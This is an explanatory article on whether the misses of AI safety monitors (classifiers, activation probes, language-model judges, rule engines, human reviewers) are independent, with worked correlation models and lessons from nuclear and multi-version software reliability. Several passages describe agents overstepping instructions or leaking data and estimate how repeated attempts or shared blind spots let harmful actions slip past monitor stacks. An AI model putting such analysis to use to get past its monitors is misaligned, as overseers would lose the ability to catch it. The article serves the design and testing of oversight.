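# Are AI Monitor Failures Independent Across Monitors and Repeated Attempts?

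## What AI monitors do and why their miss rates get multiplied

An AI monitor is anything that judges an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and can raise an alarm. Developers use monitors on chatbots to catch requests for help with weapons or hacking. They also use them on AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and browsing the web, to catch actions that would destroy or leak data. Every monitor misses some harmful cases, so developers use several at once, and they expect to eventually catch a system that misbehaves repeatedly. Both practices make it natural to multiply miss rates. If one monitor misses one harmful case in ten, two such monitors should together miss one in a hundred. This calculation is correct only if the failures are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't change the chance of another. Whether that is true of real monitors has to be tested empirically.

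### The main kinds of monitor

A text classifier is a model trained to score how likely a text is to be harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the classifiers that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, built to stop people from extracting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An older version had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. The newer "exchange classifier" judges the answer together with the prompt. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older pair and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, roughly half the rate. Two is a small count, and the set-ups guarded different Claude models, though Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much. Still, the result is an early reason not to judge a defence by its number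 of monitors.

A language-model judge is a general-purpose model with written instructions to decide whether some text or action is harmful. Judges handle unfamiliar material fairly well, but they are expensive. A judge as capable as the model it watches could double the cost of running that model (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 Thinking as a judge for its internal coding agents, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). The judge reviews each session after it ends and passes suspicious cases to people. A monitor that works after the fact can't prevent the first harmful action, only later ones.

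A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes as it works, rather than its text. Because the model has already computed these numbers, a probe can score every token (a word or piece of a word) as it appears and flag harm in the middle of an answer, as *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) explains. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that their best probes did about as well as a judge built on Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They also found that probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones. Google DeepMind now runs probes of this sort in the public versions of Gemini.

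A rule engine applies fixed rules. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, some rules run before every other check on the agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a list of actions, such as reading and searching files, that are allowed without further checks because they cannot change anything. Rules are predictable and take little compute, but an overly broad rule lets actions skip the checks that come after it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), nearly half of active command-line users had written their own rules to allow shell commands by June 2026, and many of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. Claude Code ignores rules that broad when its classifier is on, because they would keep the classifier from seeing the riskiest commands.

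Human reviewers miss dangerous commands too. Claude Code used to ask its users to approve each command by default, and they approved 97% of requests. Most requests were probably harmless, but people also tire. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, human reviewers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had clicked through fifty or more requests.

### Misses, false alarms and independence

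A monitor's miss rate is the share of harmful cases it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Classifiers and probes usually output a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of their exchange classifier so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats, which also determined its miss rate.

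A monitor's miss rate also depends on the cases it is tested on. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent overstepped its instructions, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. A later version missed 7% of a set of attacks from the safety company Apollo Research, and Anthropic warns against reading that figure as the miss rate on real traffic. Anyone who multiplies a monitor's overall miss rate is therefore using an average over some mix of easy and hard cases.

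The commissioned test shows what happens when two monitors face the same cases. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, one request for approval displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The classifier judged the same commands. Anthropic gives the totals and the disagreements, and subtraction fills in the rest:

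| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The 110 commands that got past both the people and the classifier are joint misses, harmful cases that every monitor in the set lets through. The people missed 86.4% of the commands and the classifier missed 11.0%. If their misses were independent, the joint miss rate would be the product, 9.5%, or about 100 commands. The actual count was about ten higher, and it could not have been much higher than that because the classifier missed only 116 commands in total. Under independence, people would have caught about 16 of those 116, but they caught only 6.

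Two monitors' misses can be correlated even when neither monitor influences the other. Suppose that 80 of 100 harmful commands are blatant and both monitors always catch them. The other 20 are subtle, and each monitor independently misses half of them, so each has an overall miss rate of 10%. Both monitors miss a quarter of the subtle commands, which is 5 of the 100. The joint miss rate is therefore 5%, whereas multiplying 10% by 10% gives 1%. Statisticians call this conditional independence, meaning that the failures are independent when a third factor, here the subtlety of the command, is held fixed, but correlated when it varies.

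### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese picture

Defence in depth means using several protections so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. AI developers adopted the strategy from fields such as nuclear safety and infectious disease control. Its best-known summary for policymakers is in the *International AI Safety Report*, a research review that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. The first edition (Bengio, 2025) states that "multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence" may be advisable, so that if one fails, others will still be effective. It also gives the strategy's nickname, the Swiss cheese model, in which each layer is a slice with holes and harm gets through only where the holes in all the slices line up.

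That November, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) drew the picture with four slices: training, safeguards at deployment, monitoring after deployment, and the resilience of society. It called current techniques "all flawed" and said that layering them can offer much stronger protection. Its explanation of the strategy said only that if one safeguard fails the others "may still succeed", and did not call the layers independent. The second full edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) used the word "independent" again, describing defence in depth as "creating layers of independent safeguards".

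None of these statements quantifies the benefit, and it would be unfair to read them as claiming that miss rates multiply. "Independent" has an engineering sense, in which one part can break without breaking the next, and a statistical sense, in which one part's failure doesn't change the probability that the next one fails. Two monitors built by different teams and run on different machines may be independent in the first sense and still miss the same cases. In the Swiss cheese model, another slice helps only to the extent that its holes don't line up with the holes in the others. Both full editions give vaccines, masks and hand-washing as their example of layers that work well together though none is fully effective. These measures work in different ways, but someone who refuses the vaccine may well refuse the mask too, and then both layers fail for that person.

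Developers' own reasoning tends to fall between the two senses. Claude Code has a probe that scans what the agent reads for planted instructions, and a classifier that checks what the agent then does. Anthropic writes that "the two layers compound" and that getting past both is "significantly harder than either alone", because the classifier never receives the content that got past the probe. This is a decent argument from the system's design, but Anthropic doesn't support it with a measured joint miss rate.

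### Multiplying across monitors and across attempts

If three monitors each miss 10% of harmful cases and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. In general, the joint miss rate is the first monitor's miss rate, times the second's miss rate on the cases that the first missed, times the third's on the cases that both missed. Testing each monitor separately measures only the first of these rates, so multiplying the separate results assumes that the other two are also 10%. In Anthropic's test, people missed 86% of all the dangerous commands, but 95% of those that the classifier had let through.

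Multiplying miss rates also assumes that any single alarm is enough to stop the harm. In that setup, false alarms add up too. Three monitors that each flag 1% of harmless cases can flag up to 3% between them. To avoid this, developers often build a cascade, in which a monitor that uses little compute checks everything and a better one rechecks only what the first has flagged. Claude Code's classifier has two such stages and blocks an action only if both flag it, so the second stage can only add misses, and multiplying the miss rates would be wrong. On real traffic, the second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%, but on the 52 real cases of overstepping it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. Kramár and colleagues built a cascade in which a probe decides alone when its score is very high or very low, and a language-model judge decides the cases in between. The combination missed less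 than the judge did alone, even though harmful requests with very low probe scores never reach the judge.

Miss rates also get multiplied across repeated attempts. A monitor that catches 80% of harmful actions misses 20%. If its misses are independent, the chance that it misses ten in a row is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. This is the right calculation when a single detection is enough for operators to shut down a misbehaving AI system, and it means they are more likely to catch the system the more often it acts.

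An outside attacker who can try again after being detected needs only one success. Against the same monitor, the chance that at least one of ten attempts gets through is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Repeated attempts are a practical worry in prompt-injection attacks, where people feed an AI system inputs designed to get around its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers with ten tries succeed about half the time, which would correspond to a success rate of about 7% per try if the tries were independent.

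The right calculation depends partly on what the operator does after an alarm. When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another route, and the system stops it only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If an agent kept pursuing a harmful goal against a monitor with a 20% miss rate, and its attempts were independent, it would have about a 49% chance of getting at least one action through before three straight blocks stopped it.

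The strength of the evidence from a clean test record also depends on whether repeated attempts are independent. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm that Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against Claude models with the classifier on, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. If all 720 attempts are independent, we can be 95% confident that attacks of that kind succeed less than about 0.4% of the time. If repeating a scenario always gives the same result, there are effectively only 72 trials, and the bound rises to about 4%.

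Different monitors may fail together because some cases are hard for all of them, because they share training or evidence, or because one attack works on several of them. The outcomes of repeated attempts may also be linked, since a monitor may have a blind spot, a class of harmful cases it misses nearly every time, and an attacker may learn from each failure. Which of these dependencies make it wrong to multiply miss rates across monitors, which make it wrong to multiply them across attempts, and how large is the error in each case?

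## How correlation changes the chance that every monitor misses

For two monitors, the error from multiplying their miss rates depends only on those rates and the correlation between the misses. With three or more, the chance that every monitor misses also depends on how the misses cluster.

### Two monitors

Take a set of harmful cases, and for each monitor write down a 1 for every case it misses and a 0 for every case it catches. The error correlation, φ (phi), is the ordinary correlation between the two columns of ones and zeros, meaning their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. The average of a monitor's column is its miss rate p, and the column's standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). The covariance is the average of the products of paired entries, minus the product of the two averages. A paired product is 1 only when both monitors miss, so the covariance equals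 P(both miss) − p₁p₂. Dividing by the standard deviations gives φ, and rearranging gives

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The term p₁p₂ is the chance that both monitors miss if their misses are independent, and the rest of the formula corrects for correlation. The formula is an exact identity, but it requires both monitors to judge the same inputs, as Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) point out in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*. If a tester attacks each monitor separately with prompts tailored to it, the resulting correlation can't be used in this formula.

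Suppose each monitor misses 10% of harmful cases and φ is 0.4. The product of the two miss rates is 1%. The square root is 0.09, so the correction is 0.4 × 0.09, or 3.6%, and both monitors miss 4.6% of harmful cases. Of every 100 cases that one monitor misses, the other also misses 46, compared with 10 if their misses were independent. The second monitor is still worth having because it catches the other 54.

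For a given positive φ, multiplying the miss rates underestimates the joint miss rate by a larger factor as the monitors get better. When two monitors have the same small miss rate p, the p² term is negligible and the joint miss rate is close to φ times p. With φ again at 0.4, two monitors that each miss 1% have a joint miss rate of 0.41%, which is 41 times the product, compared with 4.6 times when each misses 10%. Halving both miss rates from 10% to 5% cuts the product to a quarter, but cuts the joint miss rate only from 4.6% to about 2.2%.

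### Limits that hold under any correlation

Even if nobody has measured φ, which is common, the joint miss rate of any number of monitors can't exceed the smallest single miss rate, because every joint miss is also a miss by the best monitor. Without further assumptions, a developer who tests five monitors separately and finds that each misses 10% can conclude only that the stack misses at most 10%.

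The chance that two monitors both miss also has a lower limit, which is p₁ + p₂ − 1, or zero if that is negative. Two monitors that each miss 60% of cases must both miss at least 20%, because their miss rates add up to 120%. For good monitors the limit is zero, so in principle a pair could do better than independence, with each monitor catching everything the other misses. φ would then be negative, though for two monitors that each miss 10% it can't go below about −0.11.

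The upper limit also keeps φ from reaching 1 when the miss rates differ. A correlation of 1 would require two identical columns, and identical columns contain the same number of misses. If one monitor misses 10% and the other 2%, the most they can share is 2%, which happens when every miss by the better monitor is also a miss by the worse one. Putting 2% into the identity gives φ = 0.018/0.042, or 0.43. In general, where p₁ is the smaller rate, the largest possible value is

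φmax = √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)))

Dependence can therefore be strong even when φ is small. In Anthropic's test of human reviewers and a classifier, φ works out to 0.09. Because the miss rates were so far apart (86.4% and 11.0%), φ could not have exceeded 0.14, so the overlap was about 60% of the way from independence to the maximum. For this reason, *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), a study of monitors for AI agents, reports both φ and φ divided by its maximum.

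### Why pairs don't settle larger stacks

Suppose that three monitors each miss 100 of 1,000 harmful cases, and that every pair shares 46 misses, so that φ is 0.4 for each pair. Two very different stacks fit this description:

| Harmful cases | Stack A | Stack B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by all three monitors | 46 | 0 |
| Missed by exactly two | 0 | 138 |
| Missed by exactly one | 162 | 24 |
| Missed by none | 792 | 838 |

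In stack A, every pair of monitors shares the same 46 misses, so the third monitor catches none of the cases that the first two both miss. In stack B, each pair shares a different 46 misses, and the third monitor catches all of them. A tester who looks only at pairs can therefore tell only that the joint miss rate is between 0 and 4.6%. The range is the same with five monitors.

Multiplying the monitors' miss rates can give the wrong answer even when φ is zero for every pair. Three monitors that each miss 10% of cases could have uncorrelated misses in every pair and still all miss the same 1% of cases, ten times the 0.1% that multiplication gives. That would take an unusual pattern, in which any case that two monitors miss also gets past the third, but the only way to rule it out is to count the cases that all three miss.

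### Five monitors, worked in full

Calculating a single number for the chance that every monitor in a larger stack misses requires an assumption about how the misses cluster. The beta-binomial model is a standard choice. It gives each harmful case a difficulty d, the probability that any one monitor misses it. Difficulty can stand for anything that makes several monitors miss the same case. As with the blatant and subtle commands earlier, the monitors miss independently once d is fixed, but here d can take any value between 0 and 1 and follows a beta distribution with two parameters, a and b.

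The average miss rate in this model is a/(a + b), and the correlation between any two monitors is 1/(a + b + 1). For a miss rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.4, a + b must be 1.5, so a is 0.15 and b is 1.35. With these values, most cases are easy and a few are very hard. In just over half of cases, each monitor's chance of a miss is below 1%, and in about 6% of cases it is above 50%.

The chance that all five monitors miss is the average of d⁵ over the cases. For a beta distribution this average is a product of five fractions:

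(0.15/1.5) × (1.15/2.5) × (2.15/3.5) × (3.15/4.5) × (4.15/5.5) = 0.0149

All five monitors miss about 1.5% of cases. If their misses were independent, this joint miss rate would be 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, so multiplying their individual 10% miss rates understates it by a factor of about 1,500. The correct product uses each monitor's chance of missing a case that got past all the earlier ones. Those chances grow because the cases that get past several monitors are mostly hard ones.

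| Monitors | Joint miss rate, φ = 0.4 | Joint miss rate if independent | Share of remaining harmful cases that the newest monitor catches, φ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 1% | 54% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 0.1% | 39% |
| 4 | 2.0% | 0.01% | 30% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 0.001% | 25% |

Ten such monitors would have a joint miss rate of 0.6%. It would take roughly 1,200 of them to match the 0.001% rate of five independent monitors.

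The 1.5% depends on the beta distribution, and a different assumption can change it a lot. If all five monitors always miss the same 4.3% of harmful cases, and each independently misses 6% of the rest, each monitor still misses 10% overall and φ is still 0.4 for every pair. But the joint miss rate is now 4.3%, almost three times as high, and adding more monitors that always miss those same cases won't lower it.

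The two models have identical pairwise figures, so only the number of cases that every monitor misses can distinguish them. That number can be much higher than independence predicts. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine language models 1,000 language-understanding questions. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, while the expected number under independence is less than one.

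### Kish's effective sample size

Researchers often want to summarize this as an effective number of monitors, meaning the number of independent monitors that would perform as well as the actual, correlated set. Different measures of this number define equal performance differently.

Kish's effective sample size comes from survey statistics. People in the same household tend to give similar answers, so interviewing five of them yields less information than interviewing five strangers. If k measurements have the same variance and the same correlation φ with one another, their average has a variance 1 + (k − 1)φ times as large as it would be if they were independent. Dividing k by this factor gives the number of independent measurements whose average would be equally precise:

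effective sample size = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For the five monitors above, the measure is 5/2.6, or about 1.9. As k grows, it approaches but never exceeds 1/φ, here 2.5. When correlations differ between pairs, Kohli uses their average in the formula. This assumes that the pairs are roughly alike, but a check that doesn't need the assumption gave almost the same answer, 2.16 effective judges against 2.18.

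The measure suits a panel that averages or counts its monitors' votes. It fits less well when one alarm is enough to stop an action, because the chance that every monitor misses depends on the miss rates and on overlaps among three or more monitors, and the formula includes neither. The two five-monitor stacks above both score 1.9, although their joint miss rates are 1.5% and 4.3%.

### Multiplication-equivalent layers

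Yang's measure starts from the joint miss rate itself. It gives the number of independent monitors, all with the same typical miss rate, that would produce the joint miss rate actually observed:

multiplication-equivalent layers = ln P(joint) / ln g

Here ln is the natural logarithm and g is the geometric mean of the single miss rates, which for two monitors is the square root of their product. For independent monitors, this measure equals the number of monitors. It is ln 0.0149 / ln 0.1, or about 1.8, for the five beta-binomial monitors and 1.4 for the five with a shared blind spot, so it distinguishes two cases that Kish's formula does not.

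The score also changes with the miss rates. If the five beta-binomial monitors each missed 1% in place of 10%, with φ still at 0.4, their joint miss rate would be 0.11%:

| Five monitors | Joint miss rate | Kish's effective sample size | Multiplication-equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 10% each | 0.001% | 5 | 5 |
| Beta-binomial, 10% each, φ = 0.4 | 1.5% | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Shared blind spot, 10% each, φ = 0.4 | 4.3% | 1.9 | 1.4 |
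| Beta-binomial, 1% each, φ = 0.4 | 0.11% | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The last stack lets through the fewest harmful cases of the three correlated ones but scores lower than the second, because multiplication-equivalent layers measure how much combining the monitors helps, given how good they already are. For example, two independent monitors that each miss half of all harmful cases score a perfect 2 even though they let a quarter of the cases through, while two monitors that both miss the same 1% of harmful cases score only 1.

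When monitors have different miss rates, a score slightly above 1 doesn't always mean that the worse monitor helps. If the monitor that misses 10% catches nothing that the monitor that misses 2% lets through, the joint miss rate is 2%, the geometric mean of the two miss rates is 4.5%, and the score is 1.26. Yang calls this the floor, because it is the lowest possible score for these two miss rates, and reports the floor beside every result. A rescaled version of the score runs from 0 at the floor to 1 at independence.

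The measure is undefined when a test finds no joint misses, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The test then gives only a lower bound, which depends on the number of cases. If a set of monitors that each miss 10% has no joint misses in 100 harmful cases, the joint miss rate is probably below 3%, at 95% confidence, so the score is at least about 1.5. A test of that size can't show that the score is any higher, whether the set contains two monitors or five.

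### The beta factor

Nuclear engineers met the same problem with backup equipment. A plant may have two emergency pumps so that one can take over if the other fails, but a flood or a maintenance error can disable both. The International Atomic Energy Agency defines common cause failures as multiple failures of components from shared root causes. K. N. Fleming introduced the beta factor in 1975 to quantify them, and it may still be the most common method across industries, according to Rausand and Lundteigen's teaching slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. The beta factor, β, is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. If a component fails with probability Q, it fails together with its partners with probability βQ and on its own with probability (1 − β)Q.

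Suppose each of two pumps fails to start once in 1,000 attempts, and a tenth of those failures have a cause shared by both pumps (β = 0.1). The common cause then disables both pumps once in 10,000 attempts. The chance that both fail separately on the same attempt is 0.0009², less than one in a million. The total chance that both fail is therefore almost exactly one in 10,000, about a hundred times the one in a million found by multiplying their failure rates as if they were independent. When components are reliable, nearly all joint failures come from the common cause, so making each pump less likely to fail on its own barely reduces them.

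*Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*, a 1989 guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives a simple estimate of β for two components tested together. The estimate is 2n₂/(n₁ + 2n₂), where n₁ is the number of tests in which exactly one component fails and n₂ is the number in which both fail. For two monitors that each miss 100 of 1,000 harmful cases and share 46 misses, n₁ is 108, n₂ is 46 and β is 0.46. This is slightly too high, because some of the 46 shared misses are coincidences. Coincidences hardly matter for pumps that fail once in 1,000 attempts, but they do for monitors that miss one case in ten. The blind-spot model above separates coincidences from misses with a common cause. In that model, the common cause accounts for 4.3 of each monitor's 10 percentage points of misses, so β is 0.43.

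Both figures are well above what engineers assume for hardware. For initial screening of nuclear plant components, the IAEA's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) suggests a β of 0.1 as a presumably conservative value. Rausand and Lundteigen report that a checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, gives a β between 0.01 and 0.1 for sensors and the valves or switches they control. These values come from experience with physical equipment and expert judgment about it, and there is no reason to expect them to apply to AI monitors.

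The beta factor model leaves out partial failures because it assumes that a common cause disables every component at once. According to the NRC, this assumption is sometimes only slightly pessimistic for up to three or four components, but it generally overstates the danger for larger groups. In the five-monitor example, if the misses follow the beta-binomial model, a beta factor fitted to pairs also overestimates the joint miss rate, predicting 4.3% when the true figure is 1.5%.

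For larger groups, nuclear analysts use models with more parameters. The most general model the IAEA recommends has a separate probability for each number of components that fail together. Five similar monitors would need five probabilities, for exactly one, two, three, four or five of them missing the same case. The single miss rate and the pairwise correlation put only two constraints on those five probabilities, so the examples above could share both and still have such different joint miss rates.

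### False alarms

When any single alarm stops an action, correlation between monitors' false alarms reduces the total share of harmless actions stopped. If two monitors flag shares f₁ and f₂ of harmless actions, together they stop f₁ + f₂ minus the share that both flag.

If five monitors each flag 1% of harmless cases, together they flag between 1% and 5%. The total is 5% if no two monitors flag the same case, and 1% if they all flag the same ones. Independent false alarms give 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, which is almost the maximum. With beta-binomial dependence and a correlation of 0.4, the total is 2.6%. To keep the total at 1% with five independent monitors, an operator would have to set each one to flag only 0.2% of harmless cases. That requires higher thresholds, which would raise every monitor's miss rate. If the false alarms overlapped completely, each monitor could stay at 1%.

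A tester has to measure the correlation between false alarms separately from the correlation between misses, because false alarms come from harmless cases and misses come from harmful ones. A stack can do badly on both counts, with strongly correlated misses and independent false alarms. Suppose the five monitors have the beta-binomial misses worked out above and independent false alarm rates of 1% each, and they check a million actions, of which 1,000 are harmful. Adding the fifth monitor to the other four stops about 5 more harmful actions and about 9,600 more harmless ones.

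Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how false alarms add up across safeguards. They tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a small open chatbot, using 100 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones. With one safeguard at a time, the chatbot refused between 8% and 39% of the prompts. If these refusals had been independent, at least one safeguard would have led to a refusal on 81% of the prompts. If they had overlapped as much as possible, the figure would have been 39%. The actual figure was 60%, so the refusals overlapped more than independent ones would have. Part of the overlap came from the chatbot itself, which refused 8% of the prompts with no safeguard.

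When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran all seven safeguards together, however, the system refused 83% of the prompts, including 23 that it had answered when each safeguard ran alone. Two of the safeguards do more than raise alarms. One adds an instruction that makes the chatbot more likely to refuse, and the other replaces the prompt with several altered copies and takes a vote on the results. Together they produced refusals that neither had produced alone. Calculations based on overlapping alarms apply to monitors that only raise alarms, and they can fail when one safeguard changes the next one's input.

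## Why monitors built separately miss the same hard cases

Building monitors separately doesn't make their misses independent. As the example of blatant and subtle commands showed, misses can be correlated just because some cases are harder than others for every monitor. Software engineers found the same problem in the 1980s, when they had several teams write the same program to make critical software more reliable.

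This method is called N-version programming. The teams work from the same specification without consulting each other, a computer runs every version on the same input, and the system uses the majority output. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports that Airbus was using two separately written programs in the slat and flap controls of its A310 airliner, and that Swedish State Railways was using two to control signals around Gothenburg. Reliability estimates for such systems were based on the assumption that programs written independently would fail independently.

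### Eckhardt and Lee's model

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs developed separately don't necessarily fail independently. Their model gives each input x a difficulty θ(x), the share of all the programs programmers might have written that would fail on x. For AI monitors, θ(x) is the share of all the monitors developers might have built that would miss case x. A finished monitor may catch a given case every time or miss it every time, but θ(x) is still a probability because we don't know in advance which monitor the developers will build. The model treats building two monitors separately as drawing twice at random from the possible monitors.

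Two monitors drawn this way both miss case x with probability θ(x)², so on any single case they are independent. Averaging over all harmful cases gives

P(both miss) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

where E is the average over the cases and Var is the variance. E[θ] is the overall miss rate, so E[θ]² is the answer that multiplication gives, and Var(θ) is the excess. A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every case is equally hard. If difficulty varies at all, multiplying the miss rates gives too low a figure.

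Suppose that 90% of harmful cases are easy and 10% are hard:

| | Share of cases | Chance that one monitor misses | Chance that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 90% | 2% | 0.04% |
| Hard cases | 10% | 82% | 67.2% |
| All cases | 100% | 10% | 6.8% |

Each monitor misses 10% of cases, so if their misses were independent across all cases, both would miss 1%. They actually both miss 6.8%, even though their errors on any given case are independent, because a miss is evidence that the case is hard. When the first monitor misses a case, the case has an 82% chance of being hard, and the second monitor's chance of missing it rises from 10% to 68%. The error correlation φ is the variance of θ, the probability of missing a given case, divided by p(1 − p), where p is the overall miss rate. Here it is 0.0576/0.09 = 0.64.

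The excess depends on how much difficulty varies between cases, not on the average difficulty. If every case had an 80% chance of getting past each monitor, the monitors would be bad but their misses would be independent. The beta-binomial model used earlier for five monitors is Eckhardt and Lee's model with difficulty following a beta distribution. With the easy and hard cases in the table, 3.7% of cases would get past all five monitors, and each monitor after the second would catch only about 18% of the cases that earlier monitors missed.

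Differences in difficulty are an even bigger problem when monitors vote. Eckhardt and Lee studied majority voting and found that adding versions makes a system worse on any input that more than half of the possible versions get wrong. In the example, three monitors miss 5.5% of cases when any one alarm counts. Three monitors that decide by majority miss 9.3%, and five miss 9.6%, because most monitors miss the hard cases and outvote the few that catch them. Eckhardt and Lee also calculated results for an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000 and a spread of difficulty they considered reasonable for software. A voting system would then need 17 versions to get below one failure in a billion, compared with five if the versions failed independently.

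The model describes the average over all the pairs of monitors that developers might have built, so two particular monitors could still miss entirely different cases. The model gives good reason to expect correlated misses, but measuring the correlation for a particular pair requires a test.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Knight and Leveson ran the best-known test of the independence assumption. They had 27 students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program that uses simulated radar data to decide whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs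 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have led to about 127 such inputs, a difference of about 100 standard deviations. Eight programs failed at once on each of two inputs.

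A shared education doesn't explain the result, because every common fault found in a preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on 936, including all 323 of those. If their failures were independent, the two programs would be expected to share less than one.

Some of the students had made the same mistake. A program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two values. One program failed 231 times because of this and another failed 37 times, always on inputs where the first failed too. But Knight and Leveson later explained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that many of the shared failures came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in completely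 different parts of the programs. This fits the idea that some inputs are hard in themselves, and that people can get them wrong in different ways.

They wrote the reply because Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three former students had attacked the experiment. The critics argued that the problem was too small, the testing inadequate and the programming process "casual", and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They pointed to their own experiment with six programs, in which the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted included only one identical pair.

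Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can cause failures on the same input. They said they could find no evidence that the UCLA team had ever tested for independence. They also rejected the charge that their programs were of low quality. The programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, though Knight and Leveson conceded that the UCLA inputs may have been chosen to be difficult.

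Knight and Leveson's best evidence was a later NASA experiment, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, in which four universities produced 20 programs. The development method was close to the one the critics recommended, and one of the critics was on the team, but the programs still did not fail independently. That makes it hard to blame the original finding on careless students. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had tested and did not extend it to other kinds of software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reports that two teams repeated the experiment in 2026 with AI coding agents in place of students and also found substantial common failures.

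Redundancy still helped. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) notes that groups of three of the 27 programs, deciding by majority vote, were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. But some groups of three were less reliable than some single programs.

### Methods that find different cases hard

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the versions come from the same population, so every version finds the same inputs hard. In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller dropped this assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. They considered teams that have to use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θA for method A and θB for method B, and the chance that both miss becomes

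P(both miss) = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. If the cases that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the two methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Take the same example again, but let monitor B come from a different method. Each monitor still finds 10% of cases hard and misses 82% of them, and it misses 2% of the rest. The joint miss rate now depends on how many of the hard cases are the same:

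| Share of A's hard cases that are also hard for B | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 6.8% |
| 50% | 3.6% |
| 10% | 1.0% |
| 0% | 0.36% |

The two methods' misses are independent when their hard cases overlap by 10%, the amount expected by chance. If the overlap is smaller, the joint miss rate is lower than the product of the two miss rates.

It is doubtful that anyone can count on negative covariance in practice, since Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming it for a real system. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation in two sets of data. It was positive in Knight and Leveson's data and negative in data from an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which Littlewood and colleagues describe as rather contrived. A developer can still benefit from using different methods if the covariance is positive but smaller. When any single alarm is enough and other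 things are equal, it is best to spread monitors as evenly as possible over the available methods. With three methods and five monitors, that means two, two and one rather than three, one and one.

Other things are often not equal, and a different method can be so much worse that it isn't worth using. Suppose a monitor built with method B misses 90% of the cases that are hard for one built with method A, and an even larger share of the rest. Different cases are hardest for the two monitors, but at least 7.4% of all cases will get past both of them, compared with 6.8% for two monitors built with method A.

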